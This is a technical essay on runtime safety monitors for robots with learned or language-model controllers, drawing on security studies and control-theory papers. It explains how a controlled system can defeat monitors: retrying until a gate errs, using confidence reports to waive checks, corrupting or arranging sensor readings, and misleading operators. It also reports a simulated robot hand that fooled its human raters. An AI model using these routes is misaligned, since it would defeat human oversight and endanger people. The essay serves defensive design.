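The best-known study of these problems in a commercial robot is *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017), which examined an arm made by ABB. The arm's main computer planned movements and communicated with the factory network, and a second computer drove the motors. A separate safety board, built mostly from fixed circuits and relays, could block the robot, and the emergency stop was wired directly to this board.

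The manufacturer stored other settings, including the speed limits, brake characteristics and control-loop parameters, in files on the main computer rather than on that board. The files were only weakly scrambled, and the internal components accepted whatever they received from one another. Anyone who controlled the main computer could therefore change both these settings and the routines meant to detect excessive speed.

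When Quarta and colleagues halved one control setting, the arm strayed from its path by less than 2 mm, which is enough to spoil some workpieces. They did not test the settings they expected to wreck the arm, and relied on a technician's opinion that those settings would cause real damage. They also made the operator's hand-held unit display "motors off" and "manual" while the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. ABB fixed or mitigated the reported flaws.

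A separate safety computer removes this weakness only if the controlled system can't reach it. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes a transport robot whose laser scanners reported obstacles to a dedicated safety controller, which cut the power to the motors. But the controller was on the robot's internal network, and default passwords were still in use. Researchers showed that someone on that network could replace the controller's program. The robot then still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw. The researchers reached the internal network over Wi-Fi, but a language-model agent on the robot's main computer would already be on it.

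Erasing the switch from the diagram would not reveal this flaw, because the path leads into the switch rather than around it. The engineer must also check that the controlled system has exactly one arrow into the monitor and switch, and that this arrow carries only proposed commands.

Later work tested the software that connects robots to one another. In *Can ROS be used securely in industry?*, Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues (2020) attacked a mock factory built on the software framework ROS. All four groups of attacks compromised the message network, and three took control of most, but not all, of the robots and devices on it. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Hidden Risks of Industrial Automation Programming* covers a flaw in the ROS drivers for industrial arms. If the safety system was correctly configured, an attacker could manipulate commands to interrupt production and cause small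 unintended movements, but would have had difficulty causing damaging ones. That is good evidence for keeping limits outside the computer that issues the commands.

Standards have started to cover this. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares two editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The 2011 edition didn't address cybersecurity, but the 2025 edition requires an assessment of cyber threats and adds rules for safety settings, including checksums, and for messages that arrive corrupted, late or disguised. A plain checksum detects accidental changes, but a program that can rewrite the settings can usually compute a new checksum to match. To protect against tampering by the controlled system, the monitor needs a signature or reference value that the controlled system can't write. The standard excludes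 consumer robots and service robots that deal with the public.

Some humanoid robots have no switch of this kind. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) surrounded a Unitree G1 with the sort of components that factories certify: a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety controller that sends a stop message by radio. On the robot, the message goes to a program on the same ordinary Linux computer as the balancing policy, and that program sends the policy a command to stand still. The stop works only if the computer relays the command and the policy follows it. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, acknowledge this and claim no certification for the robot's side. They could not use the usual remedy, a relay that cuts motor power, because a walking humanoid falls over without power.

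### Retrying until the gate makes a mistake

Even in a robot with perfect wiring and an unaltered monitor, a learned controller can get a dangerous command through the switch if it is allowed to keep proposing commands until one passes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in a draft preprint, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. They call the learned controller a "generator", a term that also covers language-model planners, and they treat the monitor and switch as one gate.

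Take a robot that has to drive between crates. There are ten gaps, and all of them are slightly too narrow. The gate measures whichever gap the controller proposes, and because of sensor noise it wrongly accepts a too-narrow gap 5% of the time. The controller proposes the first gap, is refused, proposes the second, and continues until the gate accepts one. If the measurement errors are independent, the probability that the robot drives into a gap that is too narrow is

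1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With 50 gaps, it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Every check in this example works as specified. The gate's memory is intact, it responds on time, and every command goes through it. The 5% figure is correct for a proposal chosen independently of the gate's errors, but the robot executes whichever proposal passes, so retrying amounts to searching for an error. This can happen without any bad intent in the controller, because planners commonly retry after a refusal or generate many candidates and keep the best one that passes.

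How much the risk grows depends on how the errors are related. If one shared error makes all ten gaps look wider, the gate accepts either all of them or none, and the risk stays at 5%. In the worst case, the errors never coincide, and the risk is 10 × 5% = 50%. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to plan for the worst case.

### Certifying the whole permitted set

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to have the gate compute a set A of permitted actions before it processes any proposal from the controller. If the proposal is in A, the robot executes it, and otherwise the fallback takes over. Let V be the set of viable actions, those that keep the robot safe and leave the fallback able to recover it. V depends on the true state of the world, which the gate observes only through its sensors.

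Two requirements make up their "no bypass" assumption. The controller must have no other channel to the actuators, and A must not depend on content that the controller supplies, beyond what the gate has already observed for itself. Under this assumption, the first part of their Theorem 1 gives, for the worst possible controller,

P(the robot executes a non-viable proposal) = P(A contains a non-viable action).

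If every action in A is viable, no controller can do harm through its proposals, because the robot executes a proposal only if it is in A. If A contains a non-viable action, some controller will propose it, because the theorem covers controllers that know the true state and can see A. So the worst controller can do harm exactly when A contains a non-viable action, and a bound on the risk of harm holds for every controller exactly when the same bound holds for the risk that A contains such an action.

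A test that is right 95% of the time about each proposal therefore limits the error rate per proposal, but safety depends on the chance that any bad gap would pass. With ten narrow gaps, that chance is 40%, and a system that keeps retrying will find the bad gap.

To keep the risk for the whole set at 5%, the gate can measure all ten gaps first and allow a 0.5% error on each. If the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm, a gap then has to measure about 5.2 cm wider than the robot, up from 3.3 cm with the 5% test. For 50 gaps, the margin is 6.2 cm. The robot rejects some gaps it could have used, but further proposals no longer add risk, provided the gate reuses its original measurements on each retry.

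The second part of the theorem covers a whole run. If the risk that A contains a non-viable action is at most αₜ at step t, and η is the risk that the design-time safety analysis is wrong, then

P(the robot becomes unsafe at some point) ≤ Σ αₜ + η,

and the bound survives any replacement of the controller, even in the middle of a run. A manufacturer can therefore retrain the network without repeating the safety argument.

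The sum grows quickly, though. If a gate decides 20 times a second with a one-in-a-million risk each time, the sum reaches 1 after 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, and the bound no longer rules anything out. Wan and colleagues recommend a single statistical guarantee for the entire run, for example that the robot's true position never leaves a stated margin around the estimate. The gate then permits only actions that are viable at every position within the margin, and it determines which actions qualify by fixed arithmetic. All the statistical risk is in the position estimate and does not depend on how often the controller proposes an action. Ordinary Simplex, with one proposal per cycle and an exactly known state, is the special case in which only η remains.

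The rule about supplied content still lets a gate take the controller's suggestions and permit only those that are also in the gate's certified set, because this can only shrink the set. The gate must not waive the check when the controller reports high confidence. A controller that always reported high confidence could then bypass the check, even though every command still went through the switch.

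Wan and colleagues' mathematics is simple enough to check by hand, but the paper includes no experiment and leaves computing V to other work. The equality in the first part is about executing non-viable actions, which lack a safety certificate but don't always cause an accident. The theorem also assumes the sensors are good enough for a useful A to exist. Where they can't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one, no gate can be both reliable and useful. The theorem covers only a single gate. If a robot has one gate for its wheels and another for its arm, each can approve a motion that is safe while the other part stays still, and the two motions together can tip the robot over.

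### Who may hand control back

In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum tests, the network regained control once the instability index had fallen far enough. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses the same kind of rule in a Simplex design with several fallbacks. Both rules depend only on the measured state, so the learned controller takes no part in the decision.

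Such a rule checks that the machine is ready, but not that the controller has stopped making the mistake that led to the takeover. A robot standing still in front of a wall is in a recoverable state. If the controller gets control back, it may drive at the wall again, and each attempt wears the brakes and gives the protection another chance to fail. If a takeover fails once in 1,000 times, the chance of at least one failure in 100 takeovers is about 9.5%. This is the retry problem again, spread over a working day. The monitor should therefore count takeovers and, after a few, keep the fallback in charge until a person intervenes. The count has to be in memory that the controlled system can't clear, for instance by restarting the robot.

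Industrial safety practice requires a person to approve every restart. In Ding and colleagues' humanoid cell, the safety controller keeps the robot stopped until an operator clears the light curtain or releases the emergency button and then acknowledges the stop on a panel. This follows the "no automatic restart" principle in machinery standards, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds an interlock for starting and restarting. A person can find out why the robot stopped, which a threshold on the state cannot do. But people tire of frequent stops. In a survey by Quarta and colleagues with 20 replies, about 30% of respondents found the default safety measures too limiting for some uses, and 60% had customised them.

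People also need accurate information to make good decisions. On some of the robots that Quarta and colleagues studied, the operator's confirmation passed through software, and the altered display shows how that software could mislead the operator. They suggest a switch wired directly to the controller for critical confirmations. On a robot with a runtime monitor, that switch should connect to the monitor itself, and the explanation of the stop should come from the monitor's records. Otherwise, a language-model agent could tell the operator that the takeover was a false alarm, and the operator would have no independent way to check.

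The learned controller's report should never be enough to end a takeover, because accepting it would be a waiver of the kind Wan and colleagues warn against. Even a report that matches what the controller detected is weak evidence. A network that drove at a glass wall because it did not detect the glass will also report that the way is clear. The monitor can still use such reports to delay the return of control, for example when the controller reports that it is still restarting. When control returns, the switch should discard any commands that arrived during the takeover, since the controller computed them for a situation that no longer exists.

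## The sensors: what a monitor can know when its readings can be influenced

A monitor uses the robot's measured state to decide when to take over and when to hand control back. Condition 4 requires those measurements to show when a switch is due. In the earlier example, a range reading 0.3 m too long made the robot hit the wall at 1.5 m/s, although the monitor, the switch and the fallback all worked. Random errors of that kind tend to average out over many readings, but errors that the controlled system causes may not, because they can last as long as the danger does and bias several sensors in the same direction.

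### Three ways a reading can mislead

With **altered data**, the sensor measures correctly, but something changes the number before the monitor uses it. In the best-known case, Stuxnet recorded sensor values while an Iranian uranium plant ran normally, then replayed them during an attack to both the plant's control program and the operators' screens. A check for unusual values would have found nothing, because the plant had produced every one of them earlier.

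A **disturbed sensor** is one that something has covered, moved or driven outside the range it was built for. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that sound waves can change the readings of the motion sensors that drones use. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, cites an experiment that falsified a car's speed measurements from outside, which could make the anti-lock brakes malfunction. A robot can disturb its own sensors without special equipment, for example by pressing a camera against a shelf.

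In an **arranged view**, the sensor works and its reading is true, but the controller has set up the scene so that the reading suggests something false. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people compare short video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The video was accurate, but the people watching couldn't judge depth from a single camera, so training rewarded the appearance of grasping. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to see.

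Authentication helps only against altered data. A sensor can attach a code to each reading, as the switch can to each motor command, so that the monitor can reject changed or replayed readings. The monitor must check the code itself. Stuxnet ran on the industrial controllers that received the readings, so a check that finished before the data reached Stuxnet would have made no difference. Authentication also doesn't reveal that a camera is covered, because a covered camera with a secure key will still put a valid signature on its picture of a shelf.

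Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, studies mobile networks where a learned controller balances traffic between cells and a monitor relies partly on reports from phones. The paper points out that a phone can truthfully report a condition its owner caused on purpose, and the report will pass every cryptographic check. In a simulation of this case, attackers sent real extra traffic into one cell. The system stayed safe with 2 extra sessions per period but not with 5. With 5 sessions, the monitor still read the true load and correctly switched to the fallback, but the fallback couldn't handle that much traffic.

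Accurate readings do not mislead the monitor if they measure the quantity it needs. Arranging the scene in front of a sensor can mislead the monitor only when it infers something the sensor does not measure, such as a firm grip from a flat image, or an empty workspace from an image in which no hand is visible.

### Two range sensors that disagree

Suppose the braking robot has two range sensors, and the controlled system may have corrupted one of them. The robot is moving at 2 m/s. Sensor A shows 0.6 m and sensor B shows 1.6 m. There are two possibilities:

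- The wall is 0.6 m away, and B is wrong.
- The wall is 1.6 m away, and A is wrong.

The monitor receives the same two numbers in both cases, so no algorithm can tell the cases apart from those readings, however fast the processor. If the monitor switches, it may be stopping a robot that could have driven another 0.9 m before it had to brake. If it doesn't switch, and B keeps reading a metre too long, the robot may hit the wall at full speed.

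A third sensor settles it, provided that at most one of the three is corrupt. The general rule for measuring one distance with p sensors, of which up to q may be corrupt, is that the monitor can always recover the truth only if

p ≥ 2q + 1.

With p = 2q sensors, of which up to q may be corrupt, half can show one distance and half another, and either half could be the corrupt one. With p = 2q + 1, the monitor can take the median, which has q readings on each side when they are sorted by size. The median and the q readings above it can't all be corrupt, because there are q + 1 of them, so at least one uncorrupted reading is at least as large as the median. By the same argument, at least one is as small or smaller. The median therefore lies between two uncorrupted readings, and if uncorrupted readings are never off by more than 2 cm, neither is the median.

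Detecting a problem takes fewer sensors than correcting it. If at most q sensors give false readings, at least one of any q + 1 sensors is correct, so if they all agree, they are all correct. If they disagree, the monitor can tell that something is wrong but not which sensors are correct.

The number q is easy to underestimate. Three lidars of the same model may fail independently in the laboratory, but all three may miss a glass wall if the controller drives the robot towards it. In that case q is 3, and the robot would need four more sensors that can detect glass, or a different kind of protection. Designers should therefore count how many sensors a single action of the controller can mislead, rather than how many are likely to break at the same time.

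### Sparse observability

A monitor usually needs several quantities, and it can calculate some of them from others. Two range readings taken a moment apart give both the robot's distance from a wall and its speed. Wheel sensors give the speed, but the monitor can't calculate the distance from any number of speed readings unless it also knows how far away the wall was at the start.

Control engineers describe this with a linear model:

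x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t).

Here x is the state (such as distance and speed), u is the command that the motors execute, and y lists the sensor readings. The matrices A, B and C describe how the robot moves and what each sensor measures. Each entry of e is zero if its sensor is uncorrupted and can take any value at any time if it is corrupt. A system is "observable" if the history of readings and commands fits only one state. The monitor should take the commands from the switch, because the learned controller could misreport them.

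A system is r-sparse observable if it stays observable after the removal of any r sensors. Tan and colleagues report from earlier work that a monitor can identify the state uniquely despite q corrupt sensors if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the example with two range sensors. If two different states both fit the readings, each implies that a different group of up to q sensors is corrupt. The readings from sensors in neither group fit both states, so they can't show which is correct. For a single distance, at least one sensor must remain after the removal of 2q, which is again the rule p ≥ 2q + 1.

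However, counting sensors is no longer enough. With two range sensors and three wheel-speed sensors, the braking robot couldn't tolerate even one corrupt sensor, because removing the two range sensors leaves nothing that measures distance. A third range sensor would help, but a fourth wheel-speed sensor would not.

Tan and colleagues give a larger example in simulation. A vehicle moving on a plane has two sensors for each of four quantities: its position and speed in each of two directions. An attacker who knows the whole system corrupts three of the eight sensors and makes their false readings follow the laws of motion. The monitor then finds four states that fit the readings, one true and three false, and can't distinguish between them. It can still determine one of the speeds, because the attacker corrupted neither sensor for that speed and all four states have the same value for it.

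### Al-Eryani's condition for runtime assurance

In a preprint about radio networks, Al-Eryani connects this mathematics of estimation to the guarantee of a Simplex system. The state is the load on each cell, measured as its deviation from a target, and the system is unsafe when any deviation exceeds 1. Some of the monitor's channels carry reports from phones, which an attacker may control, while others carry counters computed inside the base station, which the attacker can't write to.

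The first theorem concerns a monitor that doesn't override the learned controller until the state crosses a trigger level. Such a monitor keeps the system safe against every attack on q channels if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable. The theorem assumes noiseless measurements, switching without delay, and a learned controller that can push the system in the direction the monitor can't observe. The last assumption fails in some networks with few actuators, so the attack used in the proof doesn't work there.

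The theorem must be restricted to monitors that wait for the trigger level, because a monitor could otherwise always keep the system safe by switching to the fallback whenever any state that fits the readings is dangerous. The theorem is about whether a monitor can keep the system safe and also leave the learned controller alone when nothing is wrong.

For a ring of six cells that tolerates one corrupt channel, Al-Eryani constructed an attack on two channels and ran it against five monitors:

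| How the monitor treats the states that fit the readings | Switches at | Largest deviation (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Believes one of them, which the attacker chooses | Never | 52.9 |
| Ignores the question and fits all channels by least squares | Step 14 | 0.77 |
| Switches as soon as they disagree | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Switches when any of them passes the trigger level | Step 13 | 0.58 |
| Same rule, but without updating an old estimate | Step 18 | 18.5 |

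The fourth monitor is the best of these designs, since it can't miss the danger and it interrupts later than the third. But a designer can easily ruin it, as the fifth shows, because the calculation needs several consecutive readings and gives the state at the start of that period. If the braking robot used five readings taken 0.05 s apart, the result would be 0.2 s old, and the robot would be 0.4 m closer to the wall than estimated. The monitor has to use that result to calculate the present state before it compares anything with a threshold.

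A monitor only needs to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on, not the full state. Al-Eryani's second theorem therefore replaces full observability with the weaker condition that the remaining channels determine the safety-relevant quantity. On the six-cell ring, this raises the number of corrupt channels the system tolerates from 1 to 2 if safety depends on a single cell, and to 3 if it depends on the total load. For some other definitions of safety, the number stays at 1.

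The robot with two range sensors and three wheel sensors shows why this works. If its monitor only enforces a speed limit, all five sensors are useful, because the monitor can also calculate speed from the range readings when the wall is stationary. It can then take the median of the five speeds and tolerate two corrupt sensors, whereas it could tolerate none if it needed the distance to the wall.

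**Sensors the attacker can't reach.** The standard condition doesn't restrict which channels can be corrupt. Under that assumption, the ring with three counters and six phone channels tolerates 2 corrupt channels. If the attacker can corrupt only phone channels, it tolerates all 6, because the three counters determine the state by themselves and the monitor can ignore the phones. Two counters can't determine the state by themselves, and with only two the ring tolerates 1 corrupt channel under either assumption.

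**Noise.** With noisy readings, the first theorem's condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. If the noise can occasionally be very large, no finite set of readings rules out a wrong state with certainty. For noise with a known limit v, Al-Eryani shows that the fourth monitor in the table is still always safe. It also leaves the learned controller alone whenever the true deviation is below τ₀ if and only if

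γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀),

where τ is the trigger level and γ measures how strongly the safety-relevant quantity shows up in the readings after the removal of the worst 2q channels. In one example γ is 0.913 and the gap τ − τ₀ is 0.1. A noise limit of 0.03 requires γ to be at least 0.6, which it is, but a limit of 0.1 requires 2.0. A designer who shrinks the buffer to avoid nuisance stops makes the gap smaller, and so needs better sensors to tolerate the same attack.

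Al-Eryani fitted a model to recorded data with an error of about 0.14%, and an exact test on that model gave a tolerance of 3 corrupt channels when the correct number was 1. The error had made some invisible directions very slightly visible in the model, although any real noise would hide them. The value of γ hardly changed, so designers should check γ against a stated minimum instead of relying on a yes-or-no test.

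Even when all these conditions hold, whoever can push the state to the trigger level can make the monitor switch to the fallback at will. A learned controller, for example, can always drive the robot at a wall until the fallback takes over. The monitor prevents the collision, but the controller still determines when the robot stops working.

Al-Eryani tested only simulated networks, so applying these results to robots is an inference. The proofs don't depend on what the state represents, so they should hold for a robot whose motion a linear model describes well, such as a cart that brakes on a level floor. *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018) notes that researchers have extended sparse observability to nonlinear systems, which would cover more machines. The figures of 2, 3 and 6 are specific to one small network and don't apply to robots. The attack in the proof also requires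 an exact model of the system. When the attacker's model had errors of 1%, the monitor detected the attack in 92% of trials. A learned controller would rarely have an exact model of its robot, although it could find a blind spot by trial and error without one.

### Safe or useful, when two situations look alike

In the theorems so far, a sensor is either honest or corrupt. Wan and colleagues, whose earlier theorem concerned controllers that retry until the gate makes a mistake, also prove a limit that doesn't depend on why the readings are uninformative. Take two situations, x and x′, and an action that is safe in x but not in x′. Define three numbers:

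- α is the highest acceptable probability that the gate permits an unsafe action in x′.
- β is the probability that the gate refuses the action in x, where it would have been safe.
- δ is the largest difference between x and x′ in the probability of any event the gate could observe. It is 0 if the readings look exactly alike and 1 if they always reveal the situation.

Then every possible gate satisfies

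α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts with x′, where the gate permits the action with probability at most α. Changing the situation from x′ to x can raise that probability by at most δ, because the gate's decision depends only on its readings and perhaps a random number. So the gate permits the action in x with probability at most α + δ and refuses it with probability at least 1 − α − δ.

For example, a robot approaches a doorway that is either open or closed by a clean glass door. If its sensors can't detect the glass, δ is 0, and a gate that accepts at most a 1% risk of driving into the glass must refuse at least 99% of the open doorways. Adding an ultrasonic sensor that raises δ to 0.6 might let the gate permit up to 61% of them. To permit 95% at the same risk, the gate needs a δ of at least 0.94.

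Taking more readings can raise δ, but slowly. For a linear model with bell-curve noise, Wan and colleagues show that δ is at most half of √T × D, where T is the number of readings and D is the difference between the two situations in a single reading, measured in standard deviations of the noise. More readings therefore don't help if D is 0. If D is 0.1, δ is at most 0.05 after one reading and at most 0.5 after 100. At 20 readings a second, 100 readings take 5 seconds, during which the robot would travel 10 m.

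Such robots can still operate even though the gate can't distinguish between two identical-looking situations at the doorway. Wan and colleagues list three options. Engineers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for instance by putting stickers on every glass door in the building. The gate can permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as approaching the doorway slowly enough to touch the glass without harm. Or the gate can hand control to the fallback.

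A learned controller makes this harder because it chooses how to approach the door. If it approaches at an angle that deflects the ultrasonic echo away from the sensor, δ falls, and the gate has to refuse more often to keep the risk the same. A gate designed for the δ measured in straight approaches would permit too much.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Altered data | Disturbed sensor | Arranged view |
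|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated readings | Yes, if the monitor checks them | No | No |
| Sensors wired only to the monitor | Yes | No | No |
| Placement out of the robot's reach | No | Yes, against the robot's own body | Partly |
| Cross-checks between different kinds of sensor | If enough of them stay honest | If enough of them stay honest | If one measures the hidden quantity |
| Treating doubt as danger | If the monitor can detect the doubt | If the monitor can detect the doubt | If the monitor can detect the doubt |

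**Separate sensors.** If a sensor has its own cable to the monitor, the controlled system cannot alter the data on its way to the monitor. Nesti and colleagues assigned their rover's lidar to the safe domain for this reason. The learned controller can receive a copy of the readings but should not be able to write to the sensor, since many cameras and lidars accept commands that change their exposure, range or field of view. Separate wiring does not protect against changes to the scene in front of the sensor. For example, when an elbow blocks the view of a hand, two cameras side by side, one for each computer, lose sight of the hand at the same moment.

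**Placement.** For the robot arm that hides part of its workspace, a ceiling camera is better than one on the arm, and two cameras on opposite walls are better still. But spreading sensors out isn't always best. In one of Al-Eryani's comparisons, the ring could tolerate 2 corrupt channels with two trusted counters on adjacent cells, but only 1 with the counters as far apart as possible. The order could reverse on a different network, so engineers should calculate which placement works for theirs.

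**Cross-checks.** A monitor can compare sensors with one another and with the laws of motion. If the brakes are on and the wheels have stopped, but the range reading keeps shrinking, the robot is sliding, something is approaching or a sensor is wrong. Different kinds of sensor are more useful than copies of the same one, because the same trick is less likely to work on all of them. For example, dust that blinds a lidar doesn't affect a pressure-sensitive bumper.

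Statistical checks on one sensor at a time are weaker, and Tan and colleagues point out that they fail against an intelligent attack such as a replay. A known countermeasure is to add random changes to the motor commands and look for their effect in the readings, since replayed readings won't contain it. The monitor needs some control over the motors to do this, and the changes have to be too small to disturb the robot's work.

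Cross-checks also fail when every source is under the same influence. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scores software agents by how well their reports agree. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when an attack fed all the agents a consistent false picture, no score fell below 0.48, while the load reached 35 times the safe limit. The agents had accurately passed on the false data they received. A warehouse monitor that relied on several language-model agents to confirm each other's reports of a robot's position would have the same weakness.

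**Treating doubt as danger.** When two range sensors disagree, the monitor can always act on the shorter distance. A corrupt sensor can then stop the robot but can't make it crash, provided the other sensor is accurate. For the robot arm, the monitor can use the joint angles to calculate which part of the camera's view the arm is blocking, and treat that part as if it contained a hand. Hiding part of the workspace then triggers the takeover instead of avoiding it, which also removes the training incentive to hide it.

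Acting on the shorter of two range readings makes the robot stop unnecessarily more often. Suppose each range sensor gives a falsely short reading once in 10,000, independently of the others, and the monitor reads each sensor 20 times a second. With two sensors, the robot stops without cause about every four minutes. Taking the median of three requires two false readings at once, which happens about once in 19 days. The main benefit of the third sensor is therefore fewer interruptions.

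Tan and colleagues tested this remedy on a drone. Their filter computes every state that fits the recent readings if one sensor may be corrupt, and enlarges each into a small region to allow for noise. It then picks the command closest to the controller's proposal from those that are safe for all the regions. The drone had to stay inside a square that extended 3 m from its centre in each direction, while flying a route whose corners were 2.8 m out. It received two copies of each position and speed measurement, and the researchers corrupted one.

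With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the area when a position reading was frozen at 2.5 m, shrunk to a quarter of its value or shifted by 1.5 m, but not when random noise was added. With the new filter switched on, the drone returned to the area and stayed there in every case, although with the shifted reading it kept further from one edge than necessary.

This is good evidence that the calculation runs fast enough on a real machine. It's weaker evidence about sensors, because the two copies came from a single source and the researchers changed one of them in software. Two real sensors would also disagree without any tampering. The proof assumes that there is always a command that is safe for every candidate state, which is hard to verify beforehand. When no such command existed, the filter told the drone to hover. Hovering is sensible for a drone that doesn't know where it is inside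 an empty square, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't hover.

### The case for less separation

Strict separation prevents the monitor from using the best perception on the robot. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) argue for relaxing the separation. They start from an earlier design for self-driving cars called Perception Simplex. Its safety layer detects obstacles with a simple geometric method on lidar data, which provably finds any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. If the learned system has missed one, the safety layer brakes to a stop. But it has no information about lanes, so it also brakes for a car parked harmlessly in the next lane.

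In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer takes the lane boundaries from the learned system. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for obstacles in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues derive a rule for which learned outputs it may use, based on a diagram of which function depends on which:

- It may use outputs that neither feed the learned obstacle detector nor depend on it. They put lane detection in this group.
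- It may not use outputs that feed the detector, because one error there could then disable both the detector and its backup.
- They also exclude outputs computed from the detector's results, since these would create a loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

The simulations put an obstacle in a neighbouring lane and made the learned system miss it. The car finished its route in 1 of 10 runs with Perception Simplex and in 7 of 10 with the version that used lane information. Neither version hit anything. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both versions stopped in time in all 10 runs, while the learned system alone crashed every time.

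The safety layer can also send information to the planner. In a separate simulation, the safety layer told the planner about the obstacle and let it propose a new route before braking, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs. Sending information in this direction is much easier to defend, because the safety layer checks the new route as strictly as the old one.

The guarantee for the lane information holds only if the lanes are correct. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with wrong lanes is dangerous anyway, since it may drift into oncoming traffic, and that every Simplex design assumes something, such as working brakes. Their own formulas show what the assumption costs. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error causes an unsafe action directly, f₂ the same for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. If the lanes are wrong and the learned system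 misses an obstacle, the probability of an unsafe action is

Perception Simplex: f₁

Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

Learned system alone: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂.

The size of the increase, which Bansal and colleagues call marginal, depends on the values of f₁, f₂ and f₃. With f₁ = 0.1 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.9, the three probabilities are 10%, 83% and 91%, so the safety layer has lost most of its value in the case where two things go wrong together.

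That case may not be rare, because in the experiments one neural network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar. A confusing image could make both wrong, even though neither depends on the other in the diagram. The evaluation also assumed working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lanes, so it didn't test the situation in which the designs differ most.

The trade may still be worth making for ordinary faults, because people switch off a safety system that stops for every parked car. It is much harder to justify when tampering is the concern, because the controlled system can write to the lane output, and a false lane boundary is enough to make the safety layer ignore an obstacle ahead. Training may even favour such errors if the manufacturer retrains the network on drives with few emergency stops.

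Designers can get part of the benefit without that risk. The safety layer can add any obstacle the learned system reports to those it detects itself, since an extra obstacle can only make it more cautious. It should disregard an obstacle only on evidence from outside the controlled system, such as a stored lane map combined with a position estimate from the monitor's own sensors.

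## The fallback: keeping recovery possible, and restarting from read-only memory

A monitor with accurate readings can hand over to the fallback at the right moment, but the robot is safe only if the fallback can still stop it. Condition 5 can fail even when the fallback's code and data are unaltered. The learned controller can cause this by driving the robot into a state from which the fallback cannot recover it, or by using up something the fallback needs.

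Suppose the braking robot picks up a load as heavy as itself. The brakes produce the same force as before, so the deceleration halves to 2 m/s², as on the wet floor in the earlier example, and the stopping distance from 2 m/s doubles to 1.0 m. With 0.2 m for the reaction delay, the monitor should now switch 1.2 m from the wall instead of 0.7 m. (This assumes that the brakes are the limit. If the tyres slip first, the load also presses them harder onto the floor, and the deceleration changes little.)

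No one has tampered with the robot, since picking up loads is its job. The designer can have the monitor always assume the heaviest load, but then an empty robot stops half a metre too early. A load sensor wired to the monitor avoids that. The monitor can also enforce a lower speed limit for a loaded robot, since at 1.48 m/s, 0.7 m is again enough to stop in.

Ordinary work can use up other things the fallback depends on:

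| What the fallback needs | How the learned controller can use it up | What the monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | Driving far from the charger | The remaining charge against what the recovery needs |
| Brakes | Hard stops that heat and wear them | The deceleration in a test stop, far from any obstacle |
| Grip | Driving onto a wet floor or a ramp | Wheel slip and slope |
| Free space | Entering a dead end | Whether the whole path of the recovery is clear |
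| A stored plan | Leaving the place where the plan starts | Whether the plan still works from the present state |

### The worst command during the delay

When the monitor decides to switch, the learned controller keeps control during the reaction delay. If the robot is already at top speed, the controller can do little in that time because the gearing prevents the robot from going faster, but at lower speeds it can still make the robot accelerate.

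Let v be the robot's speed, τ the delay, A the strongest acceleration the motors can produce and b the braking rate. In the worst case the robot accelerates fully throughout the delay. It covers vτ + Aτ²/2, reaches a speed of v + Aτ and then has to stop. The monitor must therefore switch no closer to the wall than

d = vτ + Aτ²/2 + (v + Aτ)²/(2b).

At 1 m/s, with τ = 0.1 s, A = 5 m/s² and b = 4 m/s², this gives 0.41 m. A monitor designed for constant speed before braking would switch at 0.225 m. If the controller accelerates at that moment, the robot is 0.1 m from the wall and moving at 1.5 m/s when braking starts. It hits the wall at 1.2 m/s, faster than the 1 m/s it was moving when the monitor switched.

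The monitor usually checks that every state on the way is safe and that the last one is recoverable. Both conditions must therefore hold for any command the learned controller sends during the delay, so the check has to cover everything the motors can physically do. Basing the buffer on the strongest acceleration seen in a month of logs would make it smaller. That would be reasonable protection against chance events, but a retrained controller may drive in ways the logs don't contain.

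A monitor can use a smaller buffer if it checks each command before releasing it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule for this in a design for recovering from software faults. The monitor predicts which states would result if the plant ran under the complex controller for one more interval and under the fallback from then on. If any of those states is unsafe, the fallback takes over at once. The monitor no longer has to consider every possible command, but it needs complete control over what reaches the motors.

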